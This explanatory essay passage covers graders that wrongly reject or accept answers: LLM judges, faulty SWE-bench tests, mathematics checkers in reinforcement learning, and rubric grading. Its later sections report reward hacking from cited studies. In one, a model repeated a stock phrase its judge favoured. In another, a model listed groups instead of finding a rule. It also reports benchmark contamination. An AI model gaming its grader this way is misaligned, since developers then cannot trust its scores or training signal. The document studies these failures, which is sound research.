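Judge A has the same response sets as the raters but leans towards "yes" when undecided. Judge B never takes "left" to mean the driver's left. Standard validation ranks judge B higher because its usual answer matches the gold label and judge A's doesn't. Comparing the percentages of "yes" answers also favours judge B, whose 0 percent is closer to the raters' 25 percent than judge A's 55 percent is. Only the response sets show that judge A interprets the question as the raters do.

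### How much worse the chosen judge was

In the first version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues tested this with five language models as judges on Civil Comments, a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The original raters could choose only one label per comment, so the researchers had to assume a probability, $\beta$, that someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They treated a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label, and measured how often each judge reached the same decision.

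With $\beta$ at 0, standard validation chose Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best of the five judges, which matched 61 percent of the decisions. With $\beta$ at 0.3, it still chose Sonnet 3.5, which matched 55 percent, while Mistral Small matched 84 percent. This is a relative shortfall of about 34 percent, the figure that the first version reports. But Mistral Small matched only 6 percent when $\beta$ was 0, so the best choice of judge depended on $\beta$, which nobody had measured.

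In the final version, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the judges selected by standard validation performed up to 31 percent worse than those selected with response sets.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding the missing option to the form where possible, or asking for response sets. They also recommend collecting more than one rating per item. In their simulations, the judges selected using one rating per item and a complete set of options were as good as those selected using three ratings per item and an incomplete set. For developers who have only forced-choice ratings, they advise in the first version of their paper comparing whole distributions of ratings instead of majority labels. This is usually an improvement, though it would not have helped judge A.

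In the simulations, rater error also had a modest effect on which judge scored best. However, only the simulated people made such errors, and errors in human ratings tend to affect every judge's score alike. Real judges also make errors, so this result may not fully apply to them.

### Tests that reject working programs

Coding benchmarks run a model's program through tests, which can reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that this could happen in the original SWE-bench because its tests were often too specific. The benchmark gives the model a description of a fault in a real software project, and the model has to repair it without seeing the tests, which mostly come from the project's own repair. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems, after experts had reviewed 1,699 problems to remove vague descriptions and unfair tests.

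Many of the faults remained after the review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
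| Tests demand behaviour that the description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any of these | 59.4% | 82 |

In one problem of the first kind, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A program that fixes the fault with a differently named function therefore fails before the tests begin. In one problem of the second kind, the project's repair fixed three faults, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

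The 59.4 percent applies to problems that o3 found difficult, and we expect fewer faults in the others. Even if the other 362 problems had none, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84 percent, and the best published score at the time was 80.9 percent.

A model that passes a faulty test may be relying on material it saw in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests needed an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not require, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release. OpenAI concluded that the model had seen some of the material in training. A model without that memory could write an equally good program and fail the tests.

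OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete repair can pass. Human reviewers judged insufficient checking to be the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks. The best models passed 80.3 percent of the tasks, so at least 10 points of that score must have come from tasks that OpenAI counts as broken.

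Investigators in the second audit also looked at the surrounding code, to avoid calling every unstated detail ambiguous. A project's conventions often settle what a short description leaves out. A programmer who ignores an obvious convention has made a mistake, just like a reader who ignores "from the driver's seat".

Image tests also reject valid answers when their answer keys are incomplete. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four datasets used to test whether models can find objects in photographs. In the COCO validation images, the number of labelled objects rose from 36,781 to 51,487. Under the old labels, a model that correctly found one of the extra objects would have lost marks for it. Many of the extra objects were small or partly hidden, and under stricter criteria for size and certainty, the missing objects were only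 7.3 percent of the original number. The new labels changed the models' scores but mostly not their ranking, so the old labels were still useful for choosing between models.

### Correct answers that earn no reward

When the checker also supplies the reward, false rejections affect training as well as scores. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a question. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it matches the stored answer and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

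A checking program may fail to recognize that "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined about 226,000 answers to mathematics questions that a widely used checker had rejected, and found that 38.5 percent were correct. They counted an answer as correct only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual check of 200 such answers found one mistake. The figure doesn't show what share of all correct answers the checker rejected. The checker most often rejected correct answers because of ordinary words in the answer, formatting or differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

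A common training method compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. With a perfect checker, $A_i$ is about 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If the checker rejects one of the correct answers, its $A_i$ falls to −0.38, the same as for the wrong answers, and training makes it less likely. If the checker rejects both, all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

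Early in Xu and colleagues' training runs, the checker found no correct answer for 50 percent of the questions, compared with 35 percent when language models did the checking. The researchers then trained a small model to recheck each rejected answer. The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B after training with and without the small model.

| Test | Original checker | With second look |
|---|---|---|
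| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% |
| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% |
| Olympiad | 31.65% | 32.40% |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% |

Almost all of the improvement came from HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are hard to check. They also chose training questions on which the original checker made mistakes, so the benefit on ordinary questions is probably smaller. But they scored the last three tests with the original checker, which may have rejected some of the better-trained model's correct answers.

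Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. They write the chance of accepting a wrong answer as $\rho^+$ and the chance of rejecting a right one as $\rho^-$, and combine them:

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

A perfect checker has a $J$ of 1. If $J$ is 0, right and wrong answers earn the same average reward. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that noisy rewards mostly slow training if $J$ is above 0, and that more computing power won't help if $J$ is 0 or below. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model's score on a mathematics test rose from about 5 to 72 percent even with the rewards for 40 percent of the questions reversed at random. With correct rewards, it reached 76 percent.

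A key that rejects a valid reading does so consistently, though. Suppose 30 percent of a model's correct answers use the car's frame, and a viewer-based key rejects all of these but accepts every other correct answer. If it accepts no wrong answers, its $J$ is 0.7. A checker that accepted no wrong answers and rejected 30 percent of correct ones at random would have the same $J$, but it would still reward correct answers in the car's frame 70 percent of the time, while the viewer-based key would never reward them. Preference training has the same effect on a minority reading when most raters use the other frame, but with a key, one person's choice of frame is enough.

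Models learn to avoid systematic rejections. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker rejected answers in English, and the model began answering in Chinese. This restored its reward without changing how good its mathematics was. A model that switches to the viewer's frame because the answer key uses it may likewise have learned nothing about where balls are.

### When the instruction is a written rule

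Some graders apply a written rule instead of a stored answer. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models interpret insurance contracts consistently, because some American judges have asked chatbots what ordinary people take a legal term to mean. In one scenario, a contractor whose policy covers injuries arising from "landscaping" installs a trampoline in a family's garden, and a child later gets hurt on it. People can reasonably disagree about whether installing the trampoline was landscaping.

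Purushothama and colleagues put 138 scenarios to 15 models, wording each one nine ways. They changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", asked whether the contractor was *not* covered, asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, and offered lettered options in different orders. Earlier, 1,338 American English speakers had judged similar questions, with "can't decide" as an option.

These changes show whether a model's reading is unusual or unstable. Whatever "landscaping" means, the contractor can't be both covered and not covered. The order of "yes" and "no" can't affect the contract either, so a model whose verdict changes with the order has no consistent reading. Slight changes in wording often produced very different conclusions, and the models' answers matched people's moderately at best. Purushothama and colleagues warn that someone with an interest in the outcome could choose the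 wording that gives the answer they want.

Fourteen of the fifteen models were open, and the other was GPT-4. The researchers took each model's verdict from the first word of its answer. Current models that reason before answering may give more consistent verdicts, and testing them with the same nine wordings would show whether they do.

Developers also use written rules called rubrics, which list the criteria for a good answer. Graders often disagree about how to apply them. Gupta and Joshi report that 18 model judges had balanced accuracies between 56 and 85 percent on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. Guessing would give 50 percent.

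A rubric can also be wrong, even when a judge applies it well. In one medical experiment, a weak judge increasingly gave credit for criteria that the answers had not met. A stronger judge applied the rubric well, but when other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78 percent of the prompts. If two graders disagree about whether an answer follows a developer's written principles, rewording the question can show whether either grader is unstable. If both are stable, the principle probably needs another sentence.

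### Graders that accept too much

Accepting every answer that fits some defensible reading avoids false rejections, but a model in training will then tend towards whichever reading is easiest to satisfy. On conflicting yes/no items, this lenient scoring accepts every response, so $J$ is 0 and a model can earn full reward by always saying "yes".

Gupta and Joshi describe a similar problem with a test of logical reasoning. Models had to find a general rule that sorts examples into groups, but the checker tested only whether the examples ended up in the right groups. After training, one model satisfied the check on up to 74 percent of the hard tasks by listing the group for each example instead of finding a rule. In another test, a model learned that its judge approved a stock opening phrase, and eventually 94 percent of its outputs consisted of that phrase.

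None of these experiments offered a model two valid readings, so they are indirect evidence about whether a model chooses the frame that is convenient for it. But they show that a model can find and repeat whatever a grader wrongly accepts. Most of the evidence also comes from small models, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen models.

A checker that accepts few wrong answers can still harm training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models with a checker that accepted numbers within a certain distance of the right answer. When the researchers limited this range to numbers on one side of the right answer, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but its errors now all pushed the model in one direction and training went worse.

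Strict and lenient graders tend to make opposite errors. Gupta and Joshi report that, on one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. An exception is a reward model they mention, which rejected 39 percent of correct answers and accepted only 2 percent of wrong ones. A single grader can also make both errors. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested mathematics checkers on rewritten answers known to be equivalent, and found that one checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the number was 10,000 or more, because it allowed a fixed percentage of error.

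### Comparing the remedies

We can compare the remedies by applying them to the same made-up answers. The car is parked sideways and the ball is on the viewer's left or right, so the two frames always give different words. Of 1,000 answers, 700 come from readers who use the viewer's frame and 300 from readers who use the car's. In each group, 70 percent of the answers are right in the reader's own frame, and the rest are one of the other three words, chosen at random. That makes 700 valid answers and 300 mistakes across both groups. A third of the mistakes are the right word in the other frame.

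| Grading rule | Valid answers rejected | Mistakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Key assumes the viewer's frame | 30% | 10% |
| Raters' response sets include both frames, so either word passes | 0% | 33% |
| Question names the frame, and everyone follows it | 0% | 0% |
| Answer must state its frame, and does so honestly | 0% | 0% |
| Answer must state its frame, and mistaken readers pick whichever fits | 0% | 33% |
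| A person reviews answers that fit only the car's frame | 3% | 12% |

The last row shows the result if the reviewer can see the reader's other answers and reaches the right verdict 90 percent of the time. The reviewer would have to check 280 of the 1,000 answers.

Naming the frame works best, but it changes the question, and it can't help with requests in which real users have already left the frame unstated. The new wording also needs care. Gupta and Joshi cite an attempt to have language models write better tests for coding tasks whose old tests accepted wrong programs. Nearly 62 percent of the new tests were defective and rejected even the project's own repair, which was valid.

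The developer can learn from response sets which readings people accept. If the raters had rejected the car's frame, the viewer-based key would have been right and the second row would not apply. But response sets describe the raters, so they can't show whether a model reached an acceptable word by reading the scene correctly or by luck.

A model can make up a frame to justify its answer, just as it can make up any other reason, so the grader should ask for the frame before showing the picture or check it against the model's answers to related questions. The logic test offers some evidence for this kind of check. When the researchers used a checker that also tested each solution on an equivalent version of the problem, the gap between the reward and real success stayed close to zero.

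Rechecking rejected answers, as Xu and colleagues do, reduces false rejections but also accepts some wrong answers. Of 1,000 rejected answers like those in their data, 385 would be correct and 615 wrong. If the second checker accepted 90 percent of the correct answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones, it would add about 347 correct answers and 62 wrong ones. Xu and colleagues' checker may do better or worse, since Gupta and Joshi note that its false acceptance rate is unreported.

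Human review costs the most, so reviewers should see the answers that a grader is most likely to have misjudged. An answer-matching checker is usually right when it accepts an answer, so reviewers should spend their time on the answers it rejects. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes other graders, such as a model that checks its own answers, whose rejections are nearly always right but who wrongly accept a substantial share of the answers they pass. For these graders, reviewers should check the accepted answers instead. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which models trained on their own majority answers until their accuracy collapsed. Buying correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.
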